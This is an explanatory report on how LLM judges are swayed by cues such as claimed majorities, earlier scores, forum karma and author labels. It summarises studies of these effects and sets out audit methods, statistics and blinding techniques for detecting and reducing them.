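Ye and colleagues ran their bandwagon test on 150 pairs of chatbot answers. When told that a majority preferred one answer, GPT-4o changed 20.9% of its verdicts, about 13 percentage points more than when the prompt stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 39.0%, about 31 points more, which was the largest increase among the six judges. But it was the steadiest of the six when an answer carried an invented citation or a stated identity, so a judge that resists one social cue may still be swayed by another. It made little difference overall whether the claimed majority was 60% or 90%.

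*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated CALM's tests with newer judges. Its bandwagon test used up to 439 pairs of answers, each tested with four claimed majorities, from 60% to 90%, that always favored the worse answer.

| Judge | Verdicts changed on repetition | Verdicts changed with a claimed majority | Net movement towards the majority's choice |
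|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4% | 19% | +17 points |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 8% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2% | 3% | +1 point |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4% | 10% | +8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 8% | +7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9% | 15% | +9 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9% | 12% | +5 points |

Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval for its excess over repetition lies above 5 points. None of the five judges from 2026 meets this criterion, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's interval lies entirely below 5 points. The results for the other four are inconclusive. The last column also shows that verdicts tended to change in one direction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed about ten verdicts in every hundred, and roughly nine of those ten went to the majority's choice.

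It is hard to say how much judges have improved since 2024. GPT-4o, nominally the same model in both studies, changed 21% of its verdicts in CALM but only 8% in the replication. Unlike CALM, the replication by Lukassen and colleagues used more pairs, put the better answer first only half the time and turned off random word choice for GPT-4o. Comparing CALM's results for old judges with the replication's results for new ones would therefore exaggerate the improvement. Within the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo is clearly worse than the 2026 judges, but GPT-4o is not clearly worse.

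Judges that write an explanation sometimes explicitly reject the cue. When one prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred a misleading answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy" and chose the other answer. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Five met the criterion for a bandwagon bias. Two models built on Qwen3.8-27B changed 26 and 27 verdicts per hundred beyond chance, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. The lack of a written explanation may be one reason for the difference, but the developers had also retrained the models, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

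The cue was more likely to flip a verdict when the model had given it a low probability. Across most of the tests combined, it flipped 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9, which supports Ye and colleagues' suggestion that close comparisons are the easiest to sway. A claimed majority can also shift the probability without flipping the verdict. For the typical decision model, it raised the probability of the favoured answer by 0.10, which would matter to an evaluator who uses the probability as a score.

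*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence from groups of AI agents. One agent made a final decision after hearing from its peers, and its accuracy fell as more of them opposed it. However, the agent was given the peers' arguments as well as how many opposed it, and it was making a decision rather than grading texts.

### Showing the judge an earlier score

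Anchoring is a shift of a score towards a number already shown in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what happens when a judge grades a text and can still see a score from an earlier round. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts of "competent but not exceptional" quality: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers. Eight models then scored each text from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

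- The prompt contained no information about earlier rounds.
- The prompt stated that the text was a revision.
- The prompt stated that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score.

The researchers drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text, but they did not tell the judges this. They ran each combination of model, text, condition and randomness setting 100 times, for a total of 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first. Kapetanovic and colleagues counted a score of at least 4 as acceptance.

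| Judge | Average shift in score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

For every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval for the shift in score lies below zero, though only just for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. Shifts of a few tenths of a point can change many decisions when scores cluster near the threshold, as GPT-4.1's acceptance rate shows. The average shift was −0.05 points for code reviews and close to −0.3 for the other three kinds of text.

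The study has only 20 texts, so it is less precise than the number of calls makes it look. Repeating a call measures the shift on one text very accurately, but the shift varied so much between texts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average of −0.71 has an interval from −1.14 to −0.25. None of the texts was an argumentative essay or a debate speech, and developers have since replaced most of the judges with newer models.

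Kapetanovic and colleagues describe the response as threshold-like, meaning that the presence of an earlier score matters but its value hardly does. In the clearest case, GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 without any history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the earlier score. The probability that its score would begin with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, and the drop was nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

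But GPT-4.1 did not show this threshold pattern on every text. On one of the summaries, its score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score, or nearly 0.8 points between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9. This looks like ordinary anchoring. Llama 3.2 3B partly repeated the threshold pattern on the creative text. The two larger Llama models hardly reacted to the prior score, so we can't tell from their scores whether its value matters.

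Two further details make it unclear whether the effect is anchoring. First, all the prior scores were below 4, while the researchers had chosen texts that should typically score between 3 and 5. Anchoring would lower the grades, but so would a general tendency to mark down any text that had failed before. Testing high prior scores would help separate these explanations, because anchoring should then raise the grade. Second, the prompts that included a prior score also included an attempt number. In GPT-4.1's creative example, the revision note accounts for 0.20 of the 0.64-point fall, and the remaining 0.44 could come from the score, the attempt number or both.

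The limited room for scores near 5 to rise is a less convincing explanation, because scores also fell when they started lower. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at 60 combinations of model and text with an average starting score between 3.0 and 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the content of an earlier verdict matters. GPT-4.1 sorted messages from marketing campaigns into three classes: compliant, drifting and prohibited. For 219 messages, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as an earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's agreement with that label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. A general suspicion of resubmitted messages would not explain this shift towards the particular label shown.

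The experiment also tested GPT-4.1 on another 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabeled. It corrected 21.6% of these errors without any history, 23.0% with a revision note and only 11.3% when the prompt contained the wrong label. A judge asked to check an earlier grade is therefore likely to miss some errors that it would have caught without seeing the grade.

A judge can reasonably take an earlier score into account. A genuine score from a competent grader is evidence about the text, and Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which other people's scores helped human raters calibrate their own. But the evaluator may mistake the two scores for independent opinions. If the second score is partly based on the first, their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right.

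### What this suggests about karma

Karma resembles both cues, but a judge may find it harder to interpret than a claimed majority, which identifies the winner, or a prior score, which uses the judge's own scale. Karma has no maximum, and a karma of 30 may be excellent for a comment on a quiet thread but ordinary for a popular post. In a pairwise comparison, though, a judge that sees karma of 85 on one post and 4 on the other can easily infer which one readers preferred, so the bandwagon tests are the closest match. If karma works in the same way, the 2026 judges would move only slightly towards the more popular post, and mainly when the posts are close in quality.

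The effect of a popularity cue could depend on its source. In a test by Hwang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave wrong solutions lower scores when they included a claim that most people agreed with them. A vote count at the top of a forum page looks less like an attempt at persuasion, so the judge might give it more weight.

Real votes also carry more information than the cues in these experiments. Lukassen and colleagues always had the majority prefer the worse answer, and Kapetanovic and colleagues used random prior scores. On a forum where readers often recognise good arguments, a judge that follows the votes may become more accurate overall, but it would still grade a good but unpopular argument unfairly.

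### Earlier votes sway people too

Readers may follow earlier votes, so an early upvote can raise a post's final karma even if the post is no better than others. Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment* quotes the abstract of *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik and colleagues, 2013), which describes a large randomised experiment on a social news site. Artificially raising early ratings made further positive ratings 32% more likely and increased final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct ratings that had been artificially lowered.

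The pseudonymous writer Gwern looked for a similar effect on LessWrong in 2012. After an author published a post, a coin flip decided whether a second account would add a comment beginning "Upvoted" or "Downvoted". Each comment gave a stock reason, such as "not enough math", but the account did not vote on the post. Gwern recorded the post's karma a month later.

The eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 karma, compared with 21 for the nine posts with a negative one. One post with 120 karma accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the first group's average falls to 33. A test that doesn't assume a particular distribution of karma gives a p-value of 0.11 for all 17 posts and 0.20 without that post. These results are compatible with both a large effect and no effect, so they don't show whether the comments changed anyone's vote.

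LessWrong readers did score the negative comments lower, at about −6 karma on average, while the positive ones stayed close to zero. Gwern takes this as a sign that readers are harsher on poorly supported criticism than on empty praise.

Some people also react against popularity. One commenter on *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* said that high karma made them more motivated to look for a serious flaw in a post. LLM judges could in principle do the same, so an evaluator should not assume that high karma always raises a grade.

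Another objection in that discussion is that readers need karma to decide what to read. They skip most of what they scroll past, and a score at the bottom of a long comment comes too late to help. This is a good reason to show karma to people who are browsing, but it doesn't apply to an LLM judge, because the evaluator has already decided what the judge reads.

### Grading forum posts and comparing the grades with karma

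Researchers also use karma to check a judge's grades. Brooks, Botas and Gordon (2025) did this for the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. They took every fourth post, in chronological order, from those published since the start of 2024. They then had a model score each one from 1 to 10, using a rubric and relevant context from earlier posts.

The rubrics covered six desirable qualities. These included how well the reasoning and the evidence supported the main claims, and overall epistemic quality, or roughly how good a guide the post is to what to believe. The researchers also had the model estimate other features, such as how controversial a post was, how clickable its title was and how famous its author was. They acknowledged that comparing the model's grades with philosophers' grades of the same posts would have been a better check, but they compared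 them with karma first because it was easier.

When simply asked to rate a post's "holistic epistemic quality", more capable models in the GPT-5 series gave grades that correlated more strongly with karma. A more careful prompt also increased the correlation for GPT-5 mini. The researchers conclude that the grades track real epistemic quality to some extent, and that a higher correlation probably indicates a better grader.

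This interpretation is reasonable if voters mostly reward good reasoning, but a capable model may also be better at recognising what EA Forum readers like. One reader objected that the grades might measure tone or linguistic complexity, which could also correlate with karma. Another noticed that the system gave a particularly high epistemic grade to a news update with job listings. One odd grade proves little about thousands of posts, but it suggests that the model sometimes rewarded something other than argument.

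In response to the first objection, the project's defender reported in the discussion that the quality grades correlated more with karma, while the controversy scores correlated more with the number of comments, so the model wasn't simply giving the same score under different names. But this doesn't rule out an effect of tone or complexity, because voters could reward polished writing while controversial claims attract comments.

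Brooks and colleagues also accept that a post's text can reveal information about its author, which may predict karma without making the argument any better. Suppose a well-known researcher begins a post with "In my last report for this organisation". Readers may upvote the post because they trust the researcher, and a judge that recognises the researcher may give the post a higher grade for the same reason. The grade and the karma would then agree even if neither reflected the quality of the reasoning.

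The researchers found that estimated author fame correlated somewhat more with the quality grades than with engagement measures, which they call perhaps reassuring for the EA community. Famous authors may well write better posts. But the same system estimated the fame and graded the quality, so the correlation could also arise because the system graded posts higher when it thought the author was famous.

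The models might have memorised posts' karma during training, but the researchers doubt that this explains the result. The correlations were similar for posts published before and after the models' training data ended.

The project also led to a writing assistant called Winnow, which has five AI reviewers built around qualities that correlated with karma, such as cooperativeness, precision and the use of evidence. Better evidence and clearer reasoning would improve most posts, but if the reviewers' advice also reflects this audience's tastes, writers who follow it may earn more karma and higher grades without arguing any better. The correlation between grades and karma could then rise because writers had adapted their posts to both.

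### When the judge has already seen the karma

Checking a judge against karma is circular if the judge's prompt contains the karma. Suppose an evaluator grades a set of posts with a judge that isn't shown the votes. Let G be this blind grade, K the karma and Q the true quality, each scaled to a variance of 1. The blind grade correlates with quality at 0.40, karma correlates with quality at 0.50, and the blind grade correlates with karma at only 0.20.

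The evaluator then pastes the posts in again with their karma, and the judge adds half of the karma to its grade, so that M = G + 0.5K. The variance of the new grade is

1 + 0.5² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 1.45

Its correlation with karma is

(0.20 + 0.5) / √1.45 = 0.58

and its correlation with quality is

(0.40 + 0.5 × 0.50) / √1.45 = 0.54

Adding karma to the pasted text raises the correlation between the judge's grades and quality from 0.40 to 0.54, but the judge assesses the text itself exactly as it did before. The whole improvement comes from karma, which the evaluator already had. An evaluator who measures the judge against karma would see the correlation almost triple, from 0.20 to 0.58, and might wrongly conclude that the judge had become far better at assessing arguments.

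The evaluator would do better to keep the grade blind and add the karma afterwards. The highest correlation with quality that a weighted sum of the two can reach is

√[(0.40² + 0.50² − 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20) / (1 − 0.20²)] = 0.59

This requires weighting karma 1.4 times as heavily as the blind grade. To find the best weights, the evaluator needs to have measured the quality of some posts in another way, but even equal weights give 0.58. When the judge sees the karma, the evaluator can't choose karma's weight and usually doesn't know it.

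The table shows what happens as the judge gives karma more weight.

| Grade | Correlation with karma | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| G (blind) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| G + 0.5K | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| G + 1.4K | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| G + 5K | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| K (karma alone) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Above a weight of 1.4, the correlation with karma keeps rising while the correlation with quality falls. An evaluator who chose prompts by their agreement with karma would end up with a judge that correlates perfectly with karma only because it repeats the vote count.

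Hiding the karma prevents the judge from copying it, but doesn't make karma a neutral measure of quality. Brooks and colleagues asked readers whether researchers could tune graders on karma. If voters reward length or a familiar style, tuning on karma may favour a blind judge that rewards the same things, as in the earlier example about length. Karma could still help identify very poor judges. To choose between good ones, the evaluator needs grades from people who have read the arguments carefully without seeing the votes.

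Showing karma to the judge does the most harm when the goal is to find good posts that readers have missed, which was one of the uses Brooks and colleagues had in mind. Suppose post A has a blind grade 1.5 standard deviations above average and karma 1 standard deviation below, while post B has a blind grade 0.8 above average and karma 1 above. The blind judge ranks A first. If the judge sees karma and adds half of it to the grade, A falls to 1.0 and B rises to 1.3, so the neglected post now ranks below the popular one.

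## How can an evaluator find out whether a judge is being swayed?

An evaluator can test whether a cue, such as the author, the votes or the layout, sways a judge by changing the cue and measuring how the grade changes. This is more reliable than reading the judge's explanation for mentions of the cue, which is easier but not enough, because judges often leave out the cues that change their verdicts.

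### What explanations leave out

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from the creative-writing benchmark LitBench. They added an invented label to each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)". The labels gave the text's source (human, expert, LLM or unknown), its date (1950 or 2025), or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. They then ran every pair again with the labels swapped.

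The table shows the results for source, date and education labels on the stories. The shift is how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first story when it had the favoured label than when the second story had it. The other columns show how many explanations mentioned the label.

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Date mentioned | Shift towards "human" over "LLM" | Source mentioned | Shift towards "educated" | Education mentioned |
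|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's shift means that the date labels decided at least 71 of the 100 pairs, but none of its explanations mentioned them. An explanation can be accurate without mentioning a label that made no difference, so a low mention rate is less informative when the shift is small.

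Judges can also mention a cue that has no clear effect. On the factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Gemma 3 27B mentioned it in 25%, and its verdicts shifted by 0 points. A judge can mention a cue and still be swayed by it. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations of these answers, and its verdicts shifted by 32 points.

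The prompt asked for the verdict first and a brief reason afterwards, so the reason could not affect the verdict and had little room to mention minor factors. Judges that reason before deciding may mention cues more often, but the study did not test this. Marioriyad and colleagues describe the shift as the share of verdicts that change, but they calculate a net difference, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The small shifts they found for gender therefore show that the judges had no consistent preference, but individual verdicts may still have changed.

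*The Silent Judge*, an earlier study by the same lead author, found no explanations that mentioned the labels. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as coming from an expert and the other as coming from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. The two studies share their datasets and one of their judges, so they don't independently confirm each other.

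Better evidence comes from a different task, deciding on loan applications. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) had models reason about each application before deciding. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application gave a minority religion instead of a majority one. When its decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one case, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable problem in one version and said good credit outweighed them in the other, although the finances were identical.

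Tapwal and colleagues looked for similar rationalisation in five small open models. Most of their tests used two paraphrased summaries by the same LLM, one labelled as an LLM's work and the other as the output of older software. They first showed the judges the wrong labels and then revealed the right ones. With a simple prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction. Some of these changes may be a reaction to being corrected, since judges also change verdicts when a user merely asks whether they are sure.

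When Tapwal and colleagues made one summary more assertive, 48% to 67% of the judges' explanations used language that matched the assertive tone. They also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the verdict stayed the same. This is hard to believe, because under their formula a change that large would make the two explanations nearly opposites.

An explanation can also describe a text accurately without showing why it got its grade, as when judges noted that a bare assertion lacked evidence but still scored it highly. Explanations are more useful for deciding what to test. If several mention the author's standing, the evaluator should include the author's name in the audit.

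### Preparing the versions

An audit starts with a list of the cues in the data. For posts copied from a forum, these might include the author's name, karma, date, replies, links, headings and length. The evaluator should prioritize confounds, which are the cues that differ between posts.

The prompt and rubric should be tested too. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests them alongside the texts. A planning model proposes changes, which the user can edit, and each change comes with a prediction that the grade should stay the same or move in a stated direction. In one audit of chatbot conversations, the planner left out changes in length because the rubric rewarded depth.

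The next step is to make the counterfactual pairs. To test karma on the post about bottled water, the evaluator could prepare these versions:

| Version | Line added above the post | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, graded twice | None | Noise between runs |
| Placebo | "Archive number: 85" | The effect of any extra line with a number |
| Cue | "Karma: 85" | The effect of karma plus that of an extra line |
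| Damaged | None, but the post loses its main reason | Whether the judge responds to reasoning |

If the placebo raises the average grade by 0.1 points and the karma line raises it by 0.4, karma accounts for 0.3 points.

People then need to confirm that the argument has stayed the same. This is easy when the cue is karma, because the post does not change. If an LLM has rewritten the post in a different tone, two readers who don't know the purpose of the test should check that the reasons, the conclusion and the strength of the claims match in both versions. The evaluator should discard any pair that fails. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, an automatic check for unintended changes removed 42% of the candidate cues. Only 80% of its ratings were within one point of human ratings, so some faulty versions may still have passed.

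The placebo has to be neutral, with no hint of praise, rank or popularity, because a badge that looks credible is arguably a cue even if it contains no information. Tapwal and colleagues used badges of this kind. With the simple prompt, nearly all the movement in three judges' verdicts was towards the summary with the badge, though their measure gives only the direction of the movement, not its size.

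### Running the judge

The evaluator should have the judge grade each version in a new session, and should shuffle the versions. Without shuffling, a model update halfway through could look like an effect of karma. In pairwise comparisons, the evaluator should also show each pair in both orders and swap which text carries the cue.

An evaluator can also have a pairwise judge compare a text with an exact copy of itself, which should produce a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found that a judge can pass this check and still show the position effect. Llama 3.1 8B called all 40 pairs of identical texts ties. But when it compared 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it chose the same position in both orders for 58 of them.

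A judge can also pass a test with identical answers by calling too many pairs ties. Qwen2.5-32B never preferred one of two identical answers in 102 comparisons under either a neutral or a strict prompt. But when one answer was better, it picked that answer 82.4% of the time with the neutral prompt and 58.8% with the strict one.

Running the unchanged version twice provides a baseline for noise, but it can't replace the placebo. Hassell and colleagues measured how often judges changed their verdicts when they saw the same text again, how often they did so after harmless edits, and how often they lowered the grade of a damaged text. The table shows results for chatbot conversations graded from 1 to 10 and for pairs of answers based on web searches.

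| Judge | Conversations: repetition | Conversations: harmless edit | Conversations: damage detected | Search answers: repetition | Search answers: harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.2% | 5.7% | 65.4% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% | 0.4% | 13.8% |

On the search answers, Gemma 3 4B was the most consistent judge when it graded the same text repeatedly, but the least consistent after harmless edits. On the conversations, it was the most consistent in both tests but detected only about half of the damaged texts. Consistency is of little use unless the judge also reacts to damage, because a judge that gave every text a 7 would be perfectly consistent.

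The detection rates depend partly on how bad the damage is. When Hassell and colleagues had a different model write the edits, detection rates changed by 7.5 percentage points on average, while the rates for harmless edits changed by 0.5 points.

Averages can hide serious errors on individual texts. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the parts of the rubric in a different order, 15.9% of its grades for the conversations changed by more than one point. One conversation's average grade fell from 9.5 to 2.0. The evaluator should therefore calculate the mean and also read the texts whose grades shifted most.

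### How many arguments are enough?

Suppose a judge grades 200 arguments from 1 to 10, once with the placebo line and once with the karma line. The karma version scores 0.3 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error of the mean shift is

1.2 / √200 = 0.085

and the 95% interval is

0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.13 to 0.47

The interval excludes zero, so karma probably raises the grade, but the effect could be anywhere from slight to nearly half a point.

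The result is this precise because the evaluator compares each argument's grade with karma to the same argument's grade with the placebo. If the evaluator added karma to 200 arguments and the placebo to 200 different ones, and grades had a standard deviation of 2 in each group, the standard error would be √(2² / 200 + 2² / 200) = 0.20, and the interval would run from −0.09 to 0.69. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends comparing conditions on the same items and reporting an interval for the difference.

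The evaluator should choose the number of arguments before starting, based on the smallest shift that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d at the usual 5% significance level, the audit needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

arguments, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. For a shift of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 1.2, this gives about 280 arguments. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take four times as many.

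Grading each of the 200 arguments ten times doesn't provide 2,000 independent cases. Karma may affect some arguments more than others, and repeating the same arguments gives no information about new ones. Suppose that of the total variance of 1.44 (1.2²), 1.00 comes from differences between arguments and 0.44 from noise between runs. Ten repeats reduce only the noise:

√((1.00 + 0.44 / 10) / 200) = 0.072

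The correct interval is 0.16 to 0.44, hardly narrower than with one run per argument. Treating the runs as 2,000 separate cases would give a standard error of 1.2 / √2,000 = 0.027 and an interval of 0.25 to 0.35, which is too narrow. If the evaluator can make more calls to the model, new arguments are a better use of them than repeats.

For pairwise verdicts, an evaluator can use McNemar's test to check whether changes in the verdict went in one direction more often than chance would explain. The test uses only the pairs where the verdict changed. In the earlier example, 29 of 36 changes went towards the text with the cue. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 10,000.

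Testing many cues makes false alarms more likely. With 12 independent tests of cues that have no effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 12 = 0.004. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses the Holm correction for its 18 comparisons between models. The Holm correction applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and looser thresholds to the rest, so it misses fewer real effects.

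Some cues, such as an argument's conclusion, can't be added or removed without changing the argument, so people have to grade a random sample of the texts to show whether the judge's errors differ between groups. High overall agreement with people can't replace this check. Arawjo's simulations found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a precise judge's scores have little random noise to hide a small bias. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades before it will make a correction.

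### Testing two cues together

Cues can interact, which means that the effect of one depends on the other. A judge might ignore high karma on a post by an unknown author but treat it as confirmation when the author is famous. A factorial design tests every combination. The evaluator gives each argument four versions, and the average grades might be:

| | Unknown author | Famous author | Effect of the famous name |
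|---|---|---|---|
| Karma of 4 | 6.0 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
| Karma of 85 | 6.2 | 7.1 | +0.9 |
| Effect of high karma | +0.2 | +0.8 | |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of karma, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. If the evaluator had tested each cue only against the plainest version, the separate effects would have been 0.2 and 0.3, suggesting a combined effect of 0.5 instead of the actual 1.1. This matters on a forum where well-known authors also tend to have high karma, because many posts there carry both cues.

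An interaction is harder to detect than a single effect because its estimate combines the noise of four grades instead of two. If the karma effects for the two authors vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.2 × √2 = 1.7. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 points would then take about 560 arguments, twice as many as for a single effect of the same size.

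A factorial design also helps when two cues always appear together, as the earlier score and the attempt number did in Kapetanovic and colleagues' prompts. Adding versions with only the score and only the attempt number would have separated their effects.

### Automated searches and false alarms

An audit can miss a cue that nobody thought to list. Lai and colleagues built BiasScope to find such biases automatically, starting from a list of seven known ones. A stronger "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers to exploit these biases, and the judge compares them with the right answers. When the judge picks a wrong answer, it must explain its choice and then defend that explanation in more depth. The teacher reads these explanations, names possible new biases and merges similar ones. It then tests each candidate by rewriting wrong answers from a second dataset, and the confirmed biases join the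 list for the next round.

In up to four rounds, the search confirmed between 14 biases (for Qwen3-8B) and 48 (for Qwen2.5-1.5B). One was a "novelty bias", a tendency to overrate new or unusual information.

Many of these could be false alarms. BiasScope confirms a candidate if the judge's error rate rises at all, without testing for significance. Suppose a harmless rewrite changes 62 of 620 verdicts, with each change equally likely to correct an error or introduce one. The error rate then rises about 45% of the time, so BiasScope would confirm about 18 of 40 such rewrites. McNemar's test would require at least 40 of the 62 changes to be new errors. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the judge with the most confirmed biases, was wrong 48.6% of the time before any rewriting, so many of its verdicts were probably guesses.

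Lai and colleagues report that the confirmed biases raised error rates by 6.9 points on average across the judges. This average overstates the typical effect of a candidate bias, because it includes only the biases that had raised the error rate. Rewriting an answer to add a bias also makes it longer. In a check on two judges, rewriting raised error rates by about 21 points, but only by 2.2 points after the researchers cut the rewritten answers to their original length. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the key factor in the increase. However, the cuts may also have removed some of the biased content, so the check can't show how much length and bias each contributed.

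The researchers also used BiasScope to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They generated 6,200 rewritten items and kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both answer orders. Human reviewers then removed 163 items because the two answers had the same outcome. GPT-4o got 74.7% of the remaining items wrong. Because the items were selected for having already fooled another strong model, this error rate doesn't show how often bias would spoil GPT-4o's ordinary verdicts.

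The search by Arcuschin and colleagues controls false alarms better. An LLM read 30 applications for jobs, loans or university places and proposed cues, which the researchers tested on hundreds or thousands of applications using McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. Among other effects, two Gemma models approved formally worded loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones. To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise particular features, and the search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases.

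An evaluator could check an audit of arguments in the same way, for instance by secretly telling the judge to favour posts that mention Norway. Biases that BiasScope suggests need a second test on new arguments, with a placebo rewrite and a correction for the number of candidate biases.

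## What reduces the effects, and what does not?

If an audit finds that a cue sways the judge, the evaluator can remove the cue before the judge reads the text, change the prompt, change the judge, or correct the grades afterwards. Removing the cue is the most reliable option when possible. The other methods have worked only for some cues or some judges, and several may have trained or instructed the judge to penalize a cue rather than ignore it.

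### Blinding a forum comment

Blinding means removing cues such as names, votes and dates before the judge sees the text. Suppose an evaluator copies this comment and its reply from a forum:

> **waterwonk** · 3 March 2026 · 85 karma · agreement −6
>
> As I showed in my last report for the city council, people throw most plastic bottles away after one use (Lee, 2019). The bottles pollute the land, so shops should stop selling them.
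>
> *1 reply:* Upvoted, great comment.

The blinded version is:

> People throw most plastic bottles away after one use (source given). The bottles pollute the land, so shops should stop selling them.

The evaluator has deleted the name, date, votes, reply and remark about the author's own report, but left the reasons and conclusion unchanged. The note "source given" hides whose work the comment cites, and someone can check the source separately.

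Removing a karma score from the prompt keeps it from affecting the judge, whether or not the judge follows instructions to ignore such scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend this kind of blinding for earlier scores. They didn't test it as a separate remedy, but their baseline prompt contained no earlier score, so deleting the score would undo the whole shift it caused. Blinding requires a short script and someone to check its output for stray numbers.

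Blinding can't remove a conclusion that the judge rejects or a writing style that it recognises. It can also expose a bias that a label was offsetting, as when a judge overrates model-written essays but marks down anything labelled as AI. Blinding sometimes removes evidence too. If waterwonk really did study the city's litter, the deleted remark supported the premise. The evaluator can keep the original and consult it if the grade depends on that premise.

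### Rewriting every text in one style

Tone, hedging and polish are part of an argument's wording, so to remove them, an evaluator could have an LLM rewrite every argument in the same plain prose before grading. In the self-preference test by Chen, Wang and colleagues, this kind of rewriting cut one small judge's excess preference for its own answers by more than half.

The rewriting model may change the argument. Given "Bottles pollute the land, so ban them", it might write, "Because people discard most bottles after one use, they pollute the land, so shops should stop selling them." The new version has a reason that the author never gave and a milder conclusion. The judge would then be grading the model's argument, and weak writers would gain the most. The model might also remove hedges that matched the evidence, or write in the polished style that many judges favour. If it rewrites every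 text in that style, comparisons between them may still be valid, but the grades could all be too high.

It is hard to say how often rewriting does this kind of damage. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite pairs of chatbot answers, adding or removing one of seven stylistic cues. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether the answer that people had preferred was still the better one. Only 291 to 397 of the 500 pairs for each cue passed. Many of the failures probably occurred because Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgment differed from the original human preference, since pass rates were also low when the researchers only added a statement of the author's gender or race to the better answer and left the rest intact. In that test, 327 pairs passed for gender and 297 for race.

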